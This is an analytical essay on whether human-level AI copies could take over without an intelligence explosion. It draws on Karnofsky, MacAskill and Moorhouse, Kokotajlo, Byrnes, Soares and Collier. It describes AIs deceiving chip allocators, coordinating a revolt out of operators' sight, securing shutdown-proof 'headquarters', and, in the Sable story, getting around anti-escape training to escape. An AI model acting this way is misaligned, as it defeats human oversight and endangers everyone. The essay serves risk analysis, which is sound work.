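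The most recent estimate covers all the world's AI chips. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) projected how many chips manufacturers could make with the high-bandwidth memory shipped from 2025 through 2027, since the supply of that memory limits chip production. They then multiplied the number of chips by the number of agents, meaning continuously running sessions of a model, that each chip could run. Using the most capable models, the chips could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once, according to the more exact figures in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. Because agents can work nights and weekends, they would supply as many hours as about 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. The same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese model.

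No single developer controls all these chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025, according to Epoch AI. If one company had a tenth of the chips in Li and Bye's projection, it could run roughly 3 million to 17 million top-model agents. Delays in building data centers could also leave some chips unused.

These estimates measure hours of work, not its quality. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work. None met its standard for an employee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Today's numbers therefore indicate how many copies of a human-level AI could run if it cost about as much to run as today's best models, though it might cost much more.

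### If the first human-level AI is expensive to run

For years, developers made models more capable mainly by using more computation in training. More recently, they have also used more computation to run the models, for example by letting them produce long chains of reasoning before answering. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, raises the possibility that human-level performance will depend on running models with very large amounts of computation. The first human-level systems would then be few and expensive, and so would have less impact.

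In Karnofsky's example, if a model needs 10,000 times as much computing power, or 10^18 operations per second, the number of copies falls from 320 million to 32,000. If it needs a million times as much, the number falls to about 320. A company could still give many more users less capable versions that need less computing power, but these would not be human-level workers.

High running costs would also make a stolen model less useful, because a thief would need a lot of hardware to run it. An AI that copied itself out of its developer's computers would likewise need hardware elsewhere to run many copies of itself.

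In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) explains that the effects depend on where developers use the extra computation. Using it when customers run the model makes each copy expensive to run. Developers can instead use it during training, for instance by having a model reason at length and then training a successor to reach the same answers more directly. This could make training more expensive while keeping the finished model cheap to run, which would make the overhang larger.

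The price of a given level of AI ability falls quickly. *The plunging price of thought* (Emberson and Roodman, 2026) tracks the cost of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, and finds that it has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives the example of GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% at an average cost of 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question, which *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) describes as a roughly 725-fold decline. This is an extreme case, since the average trend would have produced about a 45-fold decline over the same period.

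Other measurements show smaller price declines. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of a given level of performance fell five- to tenfold a year, but that much of the progress on benchmarks came from using more expensive models. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that prices adjusted for quality roughly halved each year. The price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell.

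These findings are compatible. The cost of a given level of performance keeps falling, while the best available performance may cost as much as before or more. The first human-level AI would be expensive to run, so Ord's objection is strongest when that AI first arrives. If it cost 100 times too much for mass copying, a 13-fold yearly fall in cost would close the gap in about 22 months.

That is slow compared with a fast takeover, since the same trend would not quite double the number of copies in three months. If the takeover began soon after the system's arrival, roughly the same number of copies would be available as at the start, unless the AI systems found large savings themselves. If they did most of the research behind those savings, the takeover would involve recursive self-improvement. But a system might also behave well for two years while human engineers made it cheaper to run,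 and many copies could then run without any self-improvement.

### Whether the hardware is spare

Few chips are idle in 2026, although the term "overhang" suggests that many are. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla 2026) found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Supply is also growing rapidly. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li 2026) estimated that the capacity to run agents grew nearly twice as much as raw computing power, which increased 2.6-fold.

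A developer that wanted millions of copies for its own use would therefore have to turn away customers or postpone its next training run. It could do either within days, so high demand would not prevent mass copying. A misaligned AI would have to gain control of enough chips by persuading or deceiving the people who allocate them, breaking into the systems that run them, or renting hardware with money it had obtained. If customers were already using millions of copies, the AI might not need to start new ones, but it would need the existing copies to act together.

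Karnofsky expected the population to grow after the first day. The copies could earn money to buy or rent more hardware, which is reinvestment, and they could research how to run more copies on the same hardware, which is a form of automated AI research. Both go beyond copying alone, so they don't belong in a count of the initial population, which needs only the trained model and the machines.

### Large agent teams in 2026

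Companies have already run thousands of agents on a single problem. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. About 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours, according to *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026). That is 880,000 agent-hours, or about 440 years of work for one person working 2,000 hours a year. In the same month, Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists use to edit genes. That search took about 20,000 agent-hours, or ten working years.

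OpenAI ran 10,000 agents on one task for several days and got a result that experts had sought for decades. Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million workers for 2025 was a calculation of what the chips could support. OpenAI's team was only about one seven-hundredth of that size, but it shows that a developer can run thousands of agents on one task in practice.

Neither case shows how much team size mattered. A stronger model with 100 agents might have done as well, or 10,000 agents might have been essential. People also dispute how much the agents contributed on their own. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up its method after hearing of his unpublished work, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (CNN, 2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen,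 called the enzyme result essentially the same as an unpublished finding that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, but thought people had probably guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

Both tasks were also well suited to large teams. Agents can search different parts of a database separately, and a computer can check a finished proof however many failed attempts came before it. Many other jobs are harder to split up. In a July 2026 report listed by Epoch AI, Phil Trammell argues that even if AI supplied millions of researchers, progress could be limited by how hard it is to divide research, coordinate the parts and combine the results. Copies trying to seize power would face the same problem, and would also have to coordinate without their operators noticing. The 2026 teams had no need to hide, since their developers had set the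 task and supplied the machines.

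## Could a large population of human-level AIs take over, and how quickly?

Karnofsky argues that AIs no smarter than people could defeat humanity, and he supports this with an estimate of how many copies a developer could run. He finds the usual argument that superintelligent AI is dangerous convincing, but thinks the danger doesn't depend on superintelligence. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he asks readers to imagine that another planet has a fast-growing population of highly skilled humans, rivaling ours in size, who try to bring down our civilization using only the internet. He thinks we should worry about them, even though none of them is a superhuman genius or can set foot on Earth.

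In his account, the AIs start out doing ordinary jobs. They earn money, carry out research and take on more of the economy's work, until their combined resources rival humanity's. They also secure somewhere to run where nobody can switch them off. When they are strong enough, they act together. Karnofsky doesn't argue here that AIs would want to do this. He supposes that they do and asks whether they would succeed. His conclusion that they would rests on four premises:

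- The AIs share a goal that conflicts with human control.
- They can coordinate before people find out and stop them.
- Enough of them are safe from shutdown.
- They have some way to act in the physical world, or can get one.

By recent estimates, one large company could run perhaps 3 million to 17 million agents, far fewer than Karnofsky assumed. Only a small number of people guard any particular computer system, weapon or power station, so although even 17 million skilled workers would not rival humanity as a whole, they would not have to contend with everyone at once. A smaller population could still take over, but it would have to rely more on surprise and on the access it already had.

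### Would the copies act together?

Copies of the same model should find it easiest to coordinate. If one copy learned a goal that its developers did not intend, the others probably learned it too. Each copy can also predict what the others will do by considering what it would do in their place. *Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario*, a detailed reply to Karnofsky by a self-described non-specialist, accepts for similar reasons that misaligned copies would have a decent chance of working together.

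Identical copies could still have conflicting interests. If training left every copy wanting a high score for its own work, any one of them might gain by reporting the others' plot to its supervisor. The copies would want the same outcome only if their goal concerned the wider world, such as who controls it. The essay gives other reasons to doubt that copies would cooperate. Companies might give them extra training for different jobs, and copies that kept learning at work would become less alike. Even humans, who have evolved together for hundreds of thousands of years, often fail to make promises that others can trust.

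A bigger conspiracy also has more chances to leak. If each copy independently had a 1-in-100,000 chance of giving the plan away, 1,000 copies would have a 99% chance of keeping it secret, while a million copies would have a chance of about 1 in 22,000. But copies of one model are not independent, so if one would keep the secret, most of the others probably would too.

The AIs might not need to plan a takeover in advance. Karnofsky compares them to a population on the verge of civil war or revolution. People mostly avoid isolated, doomed attacks on the government, then join in quickly when a revolt looks likely to succeed. AIs could similarly behave well for years, and investigators would find no plot because none would exist yet. But each copy would have to judge correctly when the others were ready, and copies that moved too soon would warn people. Karnofsky expects scattered incidents of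 this kind, but doubts they would lead the world to stop using AI.

### Shutdown and state rivalry

Large numbers of AIs run in a few big data centers. If people discovered a revolt in time, they could shut down or attack those sites and sharply reduce the AIs' numbers. Karnofsky therefore thinks the AIs would need at least one "AI headquarters", a place where they could run and build up their strength safely. Human allies might own it for them, or a government might protect it in return for the AIs' help. The AIs might also use their developer's machines while appearing to do their assigned work.

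*Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario* suggests that rivalry between governments could provide such a place without any effort by the AIs. At 2021 prices, Karnofsky's training run would have cost about $10 trillion, or a tenth of the world's annual output. The essay therefore predicts that governments would pay for the first human-level AI and direct its use. A government that feared attack might put the AIs in a fortified site with its own power supply and an isolated staff, which would also make them harder to shut down. So far, however, private companies have led the development of AI.

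Rivalry could also prevent a takeover. A country that expected to lose the race might sabotage the leader's data centers before the AIs in them had gained control of anything. According to the essay, the first developer would probably have human-level AI to itself for only six months to two years. After that, the AIs would face opponents with similar systems, unless the rival systems joined them.

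Governments might also use the AIs differently than Karnofsky imagines. The essay expects a government in a tense race to use them for weapons, surveillance and control of territory, because the benefits of commercial research come too slowly. Such a government would give the AIs access to the physical world, which Karnofsky's AIs have to find for themselves.

### Workers, factories and electricity

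A company might struggle to use millions of new workers. The essay gives the example of a manager at a commodity trading firm who suddenly receives a hundred, a thousand or a million extra staff. Somebody has to decide what they will all do and who will supervise them. A million drones watching a city might be easier to direct than a thousand office workers whose tasks depend on one another.

The essay itself answers that scientific research may divide into separate tasks more easily than office work does, that organizations would have years to adapt as AI improved, and that more capable AIs could manage the others. OpenAI's use of 10,000 agents on one mathematical problem in 2026 shows that companies have begun to organize large groups of AIs. But if AIs manage other AIs, people will know less about what most of the workforce is doing, which could make a revolt easier to hide.

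Earning money from inventions takes time too, because somebody has to build the product, test it, get it approved and sell it. The essay puts the time from invention to market at 10 to 15 years for drugs and several decades for energy technology. Software can take only weeks or months. AIs might therefore earn money quickly from programming or financial trading, but they could not soon take over most of the economy by inventing things.

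AIs also depend on people for electricity, cooling and spare parts. If a revolt stopped people from working, the AIs would soon stop running. Until robots could do these jobs, the AIs would have to rule through people by paying, deceiving or threatening them. Human rulers depend on other people's labor too, so this dependence doesn't make a takeover impossible. But a takeover is complete only when humans can no longer reverse it, so the AIs would not have taken over if power grid workers could still end AI rule by going on strike.

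Replacing those workers would be slow. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that a new power station or advanced factory takes one to three years to build, not counting permits. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in ten months, which the paper treats as an extreme case. In one of the paper's examples, an automated factory can build another in two years, and three-quarters of all such factories are doing so at any time. The number of factories then doubles about every two and a half years. Growth might eventually become much faster, since some living things multiply in days or weeks, but people would have to help build the first capable robots. AIs that had to build their own industry before they could act would therefore need years, so a takeover within months would have to rely on machines that already existed.

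### The feedback loop in Karnofsky's argument

Karnofsky's argument doesn't require AIs to become more intelligent, but it still includes a form of self-improvement. When the copies find ways to run more cheaply, more copies can be run and join the research, which Karnofsky writes could lead to explosive growth in their numbers. This is recursive self-improvement if making an AI cheaper to run counts as improving it.

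Suppose a million copies can double their number every two months through research that reduces the computing power each copy needs. After a year, there would be 64 million. Without that research, their number would grow only as fast as the supply of hardware. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computing power available for running AI grows about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a million copies would become about 1.26 million after three months.

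Without recursive self-improvement, the AIs have roughly the numbers and abilities they started with, and whatever access people have given them. They can't outgrow humanity in a few months, but they can still try to seize existing machines, weapons and institutions, as coup plotters do. Plotters can succeed with fewer soldiers and factories than the rest of the country has, but they need the right access at the right moment.

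### A century of progress in a decade

The AIs might try to win with new technology instead of seizing what exists. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. They think this could happen even without a software feedback loop, in which AI systems keep improving AI software at an accelerating rate. The decade begins soon after AI systems contribute as much to research as the world's roughly ten million human researchers.

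Their model has two kinds of diminishing returns. People who do research at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, so doubling their number makes progress only about 1.7 times as fast (2^0.75). Further advances also become harder as technology improves. If the number of researchers grows by 4% a year, technology improves by 1.25% a year. To make it improve ten times as fast, research effort would have to jump 21.5-fold at once and then grow by 40% a year, reaching about 620 times its original level after ten years. If effort rose steadily instead, the total increase would have to be roughly 1,000-fold.

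In their conservative forecast, MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that the largest training runs have stopped growing, but that AI software still becomes 2.5 times as efficient each year and the computing power for running it doubles. AI research effort therefore grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade, which in their model produces more than 300 years of progress. They expect physical experiments and equipment to slow things down, so they raise the required increase in effort from 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold, which is still a thousandth of the forecast growth.

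The conservative forecast excludes an accelerating software loop, but it leaves room for AI systems to contribute to the yearly gains in efficiency. Once they match human researchers, they would probably do much of that work. If efficiency stopped improving, only the growth in computing power would remain. That growth is about 1,000-fold over the decade, a tenth of what MacAskill and Moorhouse think is necessary. They also acknowledge that bigger training runs may bring smaller gains than before.

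The forecast also depends on how well research can be divided among many workers. In a footnote crediting Phil Trammell, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider what would happen if AIs did the easily divided tasks first and then spent more and more of their time waiting for experiments that must run one after another. A ten-million-fold increase in effort would then speed up progress only about 13-fold, even if ideas never became harder to find. They concede that their case is no longer clear on these assumptions.

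Even if the forecast is right, most of the progress would come too late for a takeover that begins soon after AIs reach human level. At first, AI would only double the world's research effort. According to the model, the next three months would bring five or six months of ordinary progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse also allow for a delay of a few years before the extra research produces new technology.

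The AIs could make faster progress by concentrating on one field. In the same model, a field with 100 times as many researchers advances about 30 times as fast, so three months could bring seven or eight years of progress. This is most plausible where experiments are quick, as in much of computer science. A population of human-level AIs might gain an important technical advantage this way without improving itself. But it would need to control its own research for those months, and its developer would normally decide what it worked on.

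AI researchers have also tended to expect a delay. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the median respondent gave a 20% chance of explosive technological progress within two years after machines could outperform people at every task, and an 80% chance within thirty years. The medians were the same in 2016.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

History offers some evidence that a group can seize power without first matching its opponents' numbers and wealth. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* describes three small European forces that did so in the early sixteenth century.

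Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and set out to conquer the Aztec empire, which had several million people. He took its emperor hostage, lost control of the capital, and captured the city in 1521. Francisco Pizarro entered the much larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He got close to the emperor by promising that he came in peace, then ambushed and captured him. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513, even though some of his enemies had more cannons than he did.

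Kokotajlo thinks better technology partly explains the Europeans' success, but doubts that 500 local warriors with the same equipment could have conquered Mexico. He suggests the Europeans were also better at strategy and diplomacy because they had experience of conquest and their opponents did not. If modest advantages like these were enough, an AI might not need godlike powers or a large share of the world's resources to take over.

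The most common objection concerns the role of disease in the Spanish conquests. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires*, from a history textbook, says smallpox killed thousands in the Aztec capital in 1521 and ranks it with Spanish arms and strategy as a cause of the city's fall. The Incas were suffering from both a plague and a civil war when Pizarro arrived. Another Macmillan textbook reports that historians attribute the conquests to a combination of factors.

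When readers raised this point, Kokotajlo replied that smallpox also struck Cortés's native allies, that the last battle for the capital was still intense, and that disease played no part in Afonso's victories. The reply about Afonso is the strongest, but Afonso was trying to hold ports, not to rule the surrounding empires. Besides reducing the defenders' numbers, smallpox killed leaders and disrupted command, which would have made it harder for the survivors to organize against a small enemy.

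The role of local allies changes the lesson more. By the final assault, Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish soldiers and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors, so Spaniards made up about 1% of the army at most. They won by joining one side of an existing conflict, not by defeating a large society alone, and they later betrayed their allies and ruled them too. Kokotajlo draws a similar conclusion for AI. He imagines a war between two groups of humans, one of which has AI advisers that become the real rulers by the end.

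This precedent makes it more plausible that AIs could gain power without an army of robots. It gives less support to Karnofsky's argument that human-level AIs could take over, because Kokotajlo credits the conquistadors with being better at strategy than their opponents, while Karnofsky's AIs are only as capable as skilled people. People could also switch the AIs off, a form of control that nobody in Mexico had over Cortés's soldiers.

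None of the three conquests was a fast takeover. Cortés needed more than two years and Afonso about seven. Pizarro captured the Inca emperor at a single meeting, but the Incas later rebelled and destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements, and the Spanish did not fully control the Inca lands until 1572, forty years after Pizarro arrived. AIs might work faster, especially if they already ran a country's communications and weapons, but they would still have to deal with people who resisted after they seized power.

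### An early seizure or a late revolt

Karnofsky describes one way a small number of AIs might begin a takeover soon after human-level AI arrives. If people were cautious and used only a tiny part of the world's computing power for such AI, most of the hardware would remain available, a situation he describes with Carl Shulman's phrase "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks." An AI that escaped could use the spare hardware to run copies of itself, earn money and recruit a few people to help it.

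But there is little spare hardware in 2026, so the AI would have to outbid paying customers or take over machines they were using. It would also have to grow for some time before it could challenge anyone, and Karnofsky doesn't estimate how long. Meanwhile, it would have little access to the physical world, and people could still shut down any copies they found. AlexMennen (2017) argues in *Existential risk from AI without an intelligence explosion* that AIs that hadn't gone through an intelligence explosion would exceed human ability by a smaller margin, so their attempts to gain power would be more likely to fail. He concludes that containment is more useful against them.

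A late revolt would avoid many of these problems. In Karnofsky's other scenario, companies and governments deploy enormous numbers of AIs because they are useful. Over the years, AIs come to help run businesses, operate vehicles and robots, and perhaps control military drones. They could then take power in days, as in the earlier example of a weekend lockout. People could use those years to notice bad behavior, limit what AIs control and keep ways of running essential services without them, but they would also have commercial and military reasons not to.

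A late revolt without self-improvement requires AIs to stay near human level for years beforehand. That would be surprising if AI research could still produce large gains, because companies would want AIs to do that research as well as every other job. If that research succeeded, the AIs would be far above human level by the time they revolted, and self-improvement would have helped make them dangerous. The revolt Karnofsky describes is therefore most likely if AI research soon meets steep diminishing returns, as Thorstad and other critics of the intelligence explosion expect. Even if they are right, people might still give millions of human-level AIs control of their power grids and armies.

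## Could an AI be superhuman when it is first run?

If AI research goes well, a single training run might produce a system that is already far above human level when it is first used. The system would start with the ability that Bostrom expected an AI to gain through an intelligence explosion.

Engineers write the program that adjusts a model's parameters during training. The model does no research and does not choose the method, so although training makes it better, it is not improving itself in the relevant sense.

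How far a new model surpasses its predecessor depends on how much larger or better its training run is. In a simplified example, ability rises by one step each time training computation grows tenfold, and a developer trains a new model with ten times as much computation as the last one. If the run takes 100 days, the new model matches the old one on about day 10 and finishes one step ahead. Suppose a misaligned system could take over once it was half a step better than the old model. The new model would pass that point on about day 32, even though only people had designed it. Its developers might notice the danger if they tested the model partway through, unless their tests missed the dangerous ability or the model hid it.

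An AI that was superhuman when first run could take over quickly, because institutions would have prepared for its less capable predecessor. But it would have a lead only if no rival was about to finish a similar training run.

### AlphaZero and the apes

In 2017, Google's AI laboratory DeepMind trained a program called AlphaZero to play chess. AlphaZero started with only the rules, chose moves at random at first, and learned by playing millions of games against itself. After four hours it was stronger than Stockfish, a leading chess program that no human could beat.

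AlphaZero learned from its own games, but it did no AI research. DeepMind's researchers had designed its learning method, which stayed the same throughout training. Becoming much better at chess did not make AlphaZero any better at designing chess programs.

Chess is unusually easy to train on this way because a computer can play a game very quickly and determine for certain who won. Nobody can rehearse a coup or a drug trial millions of times in an afternoon. AlphaZero's strength also didn't catch the world unprepared, because chess programs had already taken about thirty years to get from decent amateur play to beating the world champion in 1997. People prepare for the best systems they have seen, so the gap between a new AI and the best earlier one matters more than how long the new one took to train.

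Human brains are about three times as large as chimpanzee brains and consist of the same kinds of cells, yet humans have walked on the moon and now determine where chimpanzees can survive. If a modest biological change could make so much difference to general intelligence without any self-improvement, perhaps a modest change to an AI's size or design could too.

*Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* argues on physical and engineering grounds that a sudden leap by an AI is improbable. One commenter objected that if brains are already close to the best possible and progress is mostly smooth, humans should not have been able to leave other animals behind. The essay accepts that a sudden leap, perhaps during training, would be the most obviously dangerous kind, because people might have only one chance to get things right.

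Humans took a long time to become powerful, though. Our species has existed for roughly 300,000 years and lived by hunting and gathering for nearly all of them. Much of our advantage comes from knowledge built up over generations. This only partly answers the analogy, since an AI can learn from most of that knowledge in one training run. A better objection is that evolution never selected apes for skill at building technology, so a large advantage could go unused until one species happened upon it. AI developers, by contrast, constantly search for abilities they can sell, so they would probably find and release a weaker version first.

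### The sharp left turn

Nate Soares used the comparison with apes in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), an argument about how AI training might go wrong. He predicted a "sharp left turn", when AI systems start to work very well in areas far from anything in their training. Some of those areas would let them reshape the world "in the way that humans reshape the world and chimps don't". He expected that their good behavior would not carry over to these areas along with their abilities.

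Suppose a company trains a model on programming tasks and rewards it when reviewers approve of the result. The model might learn a general skill at overcoming obstacles and a habit of satisfying reviewers. If it were then given access to a biology laboratory, it could use the skill there, but the habit might not guide it because nobody would be reviewing its work.

In a follow-up essay, Soares wrote of a system that "slides into" a "capabilities well" for artificial general intelligence (AGI). This suggests that once training brings a system near a general way of solving problems, more of the same training will take it the rest of the way. Self-improvement might speed this up, but the idea doesn't depend on it. The Alignment Forum's short reference entry *Sharp Left Turn* also places the change during training.

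Soares said in the first essay that he was summarizing his view rather than arguing for it. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes also presents the opposite case, that good behavior will carry over further than ability. For example, a model could understand that people don't want to be poisoned long before it could design a poison. Byrnes thinks the two sides disagree partly because they imagine different amounts of human supervision. A model that people often correct has less chance to drift than one that learns on its own for months. He ends up mostly pessimistic.

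### Byrnes and an undiscovered algorithm

Byrnes has his own account of how an AI could suddenly become superhuman. In the interview *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*, he says he expects language models to level off before they become truly dangerous. He thinks the danger will come from "brain-like AGI", which would learn by trial and error. One part would choose what to do, and another would learn to predict how well things would turn out.

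In a 2025 essay on "foom and doom", Byrnes argues that human intelligence depends on a fairly simple core that AI researchers have not yet discovered. He thinks an AI built around it might need only about one chip to match a person. He finds Yudkowsky's foom scenario, in which AI capability rises suddenly, much closer to the truth than most of his colleagues do, but he doesn't think this rise requires self-improvement.

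Byrnes's reason is that very little research might separate the first impressive version from a superintelligence. Language models became useful early because they imitate people, who have already worked out a great deal. A system that had to work everything out for itself would seem useless until it was nearly as good at learning as we are, and by then its designers would have solved most of the problem. Byrnes guesses that the remaining work might take 30 person-years or less, which a team of thirty could finish in a year.

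Readers of the essay objected that neuroscientists have studied the brain for a long time without finding such an algorithm, so there is no strong reason to expect it within the next decade. One reader pointed out that the first versions of most technologies are inefficient and need many improvements, and thought that even a superhuman learner would need a year or more of real-world experiments before it could do without human industry.

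Byrnes answered that a superintelligence could steal money, break into computers, and hire, trick or threaten people within days or weeks. He also asked the reader to imagine that everyone on Earth had died, leaving one brilliant AI with a chip, a solar panel and two robots. It could scavenge more chips and panels, copy itself, and gradually rebuild. The reader agreed that this could work, but only slowly. The thought experiment suggests that human labor is less essential in the long run, but a fast takeover would still depend on the AI's power over living people.

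The progress of language models in 2026 makes an early plateau look less likely than it did when Byrnes wrote, but a much better algorithm could still exist. His scenario would involve no self-improvement if human researchers found that algorithm, but if language models found it, the path to takeover would include automated AI research.

### The story of Sable

In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that becomes dangerous from one day to the next. Three chapters tell the story of this AI, Sable, which a fictional company called Galvanic has just trained. Sable has a long-term memory and reasons mostly in a form that people can't read. It also performs better when it runs on more chips in parallel.

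One night, Galvanic's engineers leave Sable thinking for sixteen hours. It realizes that it could gain useful new skills by influencing its own training. It also finds a way around the training that was supposed to stop it from escaping. Over the following months it escapes, and later it uses viruses and drugs it designed to help it take over. It chooses to put off radically improving itself, and an intelligence explosion comes only after it controls the planet.

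Sable improves itself a little by influencing what it learns in training. But it does not design a more capable successor before taking over, and human engineers made the advances that led to its sudden rise.

### From self-improvement to discontinuity

Clara Collier reviewed the book in the magazine Asterisk in September 2025. In the first version of her review, she complained that Yudkowsky and Soares barely defended the idea of an intelligence explosion, which she called "load-bearing for everything that follows". She also said that an intelligence explosion played a major role in the Sable story.

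Max Harms (2025) replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that the story shows the opposite. Harms, who works with Yudkowsky and Soares at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, said the two chose an AI that couldn't improve itself much so that readers would see that their argument didn't depend on an intelligence explosion.

Harms also rejected Collier's claim that steady progress would give people more than one chance to get alignment right, arguing that steady progress can be fast and can end in a system able to take over. He compared this to an asteroid that astronomers detect late. Earlier space missions would have taught us useful things, but we would still have only one real chance to deflect it. Similarly, a weaker AI that tried to take over and failed might teach us something, but nobody would yet have experience with an AI strong enough to succeed.

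In a comment under Harms's essay, Collier withdrew her charge. She had considered several formulations and picked the most extreme, "which I now agree is not accurate". She still argued that the story needs "a pretty radical discontinuity between the first AGI and previous systems". She said that Sable overnight gains the ability and desire to escape, and that it can take over within months.

Another commenter disputed this reading, noting that earlier models in the story had already thought about avoiding retraining and that Galvanic's engineers had built the unreadable form of reasoning that Sable uses. He thought Sable's three technical advances were comparable to the differences between GPT-4 and GPT-5, which included access to tools, training on problems with checkable answers, and data generated by other AI models. He granted that the story was somewhat more sudden than he expected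 reality to be.

Collier pointed to a passage in which Sable develops new ways of thinking that its overseers can't follow. Another commenter argued that this could happen gradually and without any private language. For example, if a sincere model learned to be sarcastic, an overseer with no sense of humor could read every word and miss the meaning. Collier also objected to the book's contrast between an AI's "deep" capabilities and the "shallow" tricks people use to restrain it. She thought that by choosing those adjectives, the book assumed its conclusion that the tricks must fail.

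Collier later revised the review. In the published version of *More Was Possible*, she says that Yudkowsky and Soares fail to defend the premise of "fast takeoff", which she defines as a rapid, sharp rise from subhuman to superhuman ability. An AI could rise like this with or without improving itself. She notes that Yudkowsky, responding to an earlier version, denied that his arguments depend on fast takeoff. She disagrees, because she finds it hard to believe that doom is certain "without some radical discontinuity".

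Collier insists on a discontinuity largely because the book's conclusion is so strong. In her comment, she says the case for catastrophe may be plausible without a discontinuity, but she sees no argument that makes it certain. She argues that no fixed level of intelligence guarantees a takeover, because success also depends on how people and other AIs respond. She also doubts that Sable could do its biological work without many slow experiments. But the strict claim that self-improvement is necessary is false if a fast takeover is merely possible without an intelligence explosion, and Collier and Harms disagree little about whether it is possible.

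An AI's chance of escaping could also jump even if its ability rises gradually. For example, if a security system stops any AI that scores below 100 on some scale, and four successive models score 96, 98, 99 and 101, the first three would not escape, which would look reassuring, but the fourth would. Whether Collier's optimism is justified here depends on what people learn from the first three. If the failed attempts were visible and came close to succeeding, the developer could strengthen the system before training the fourth. If the early models never tried, or the developer ignored their attempts, the gradual progress would not help.

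### Evidence for steady progress and for jumps

Technology sometimes improves in sudden jumps. AI Impacts, a research group, searched for historical examples and found ten events that each advanced at least one measure by more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. The first nuclear weapons are one example, because they released far more energy per kilogram than any earlier explosive. The researchers looked where they expected to find jumps, so the list doesn't show how often a typical technology makes one.

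Recent progress in AI has been more regular. Collier cites scaling laws, which predict a model's performance from quantities such as the amount of computation used in training. She also recalls that Yudkowsky once expected AI to spend almost no time between the ability of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but she thinks it has already spent plenty of time in that range.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, supports her view. In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI's o3 scored about 147 in April 2025 and GPT-5.4 Pro scored about 159 in March 2026. The record rose in seven steps between them, and none was larger than three points. Three points is also roughly the uncertainty in a single score.

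However, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, three of four measures show such an acceleration. The exception is a programming test that allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools. A faster trend can bring dangerous abilities sooner without producing a large gap between one model and the next.

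Progress on individual benchmarks can look much more sudden. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was about 5% when the benchmark launched in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to the technology outlet QbitAI.

Steady progress can produce this pattern if many of the problems are of similar difficulty. A score of 5% means odds of 1 to 19 that the model solves a given problem, while 97.6% means odds of about 41 to 1. If the odds had grown at a constant rate, they would have multiplied by about 1.6 each month. The score would have reached 59% after seven months, and it would have taken about six months to go from 20% to 80%. Someone who checked only at the beginning and end would have seen the score go from near zero to near 100%, even though progress never suddenly accelerated.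 If the skills needed for a takeover behave similarly, a model that usually succeeds at one might come only a release or two after a model that can barely attempt it.

The sharpest recent change is in pretraining loss, which measures how badly a language model predicts text during pretraining, the stage in which it learns to do so. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the results of OpenAI's models on a sample of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a study for the nonprofit evaluator METR, found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. By this estimate, the improvement from February to November 2026 would have taken more than five years at the earlier rate.

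The graph may exaggerate the change. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that during the period OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens, and that the figures may not correct for this. The code sample is also small. Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

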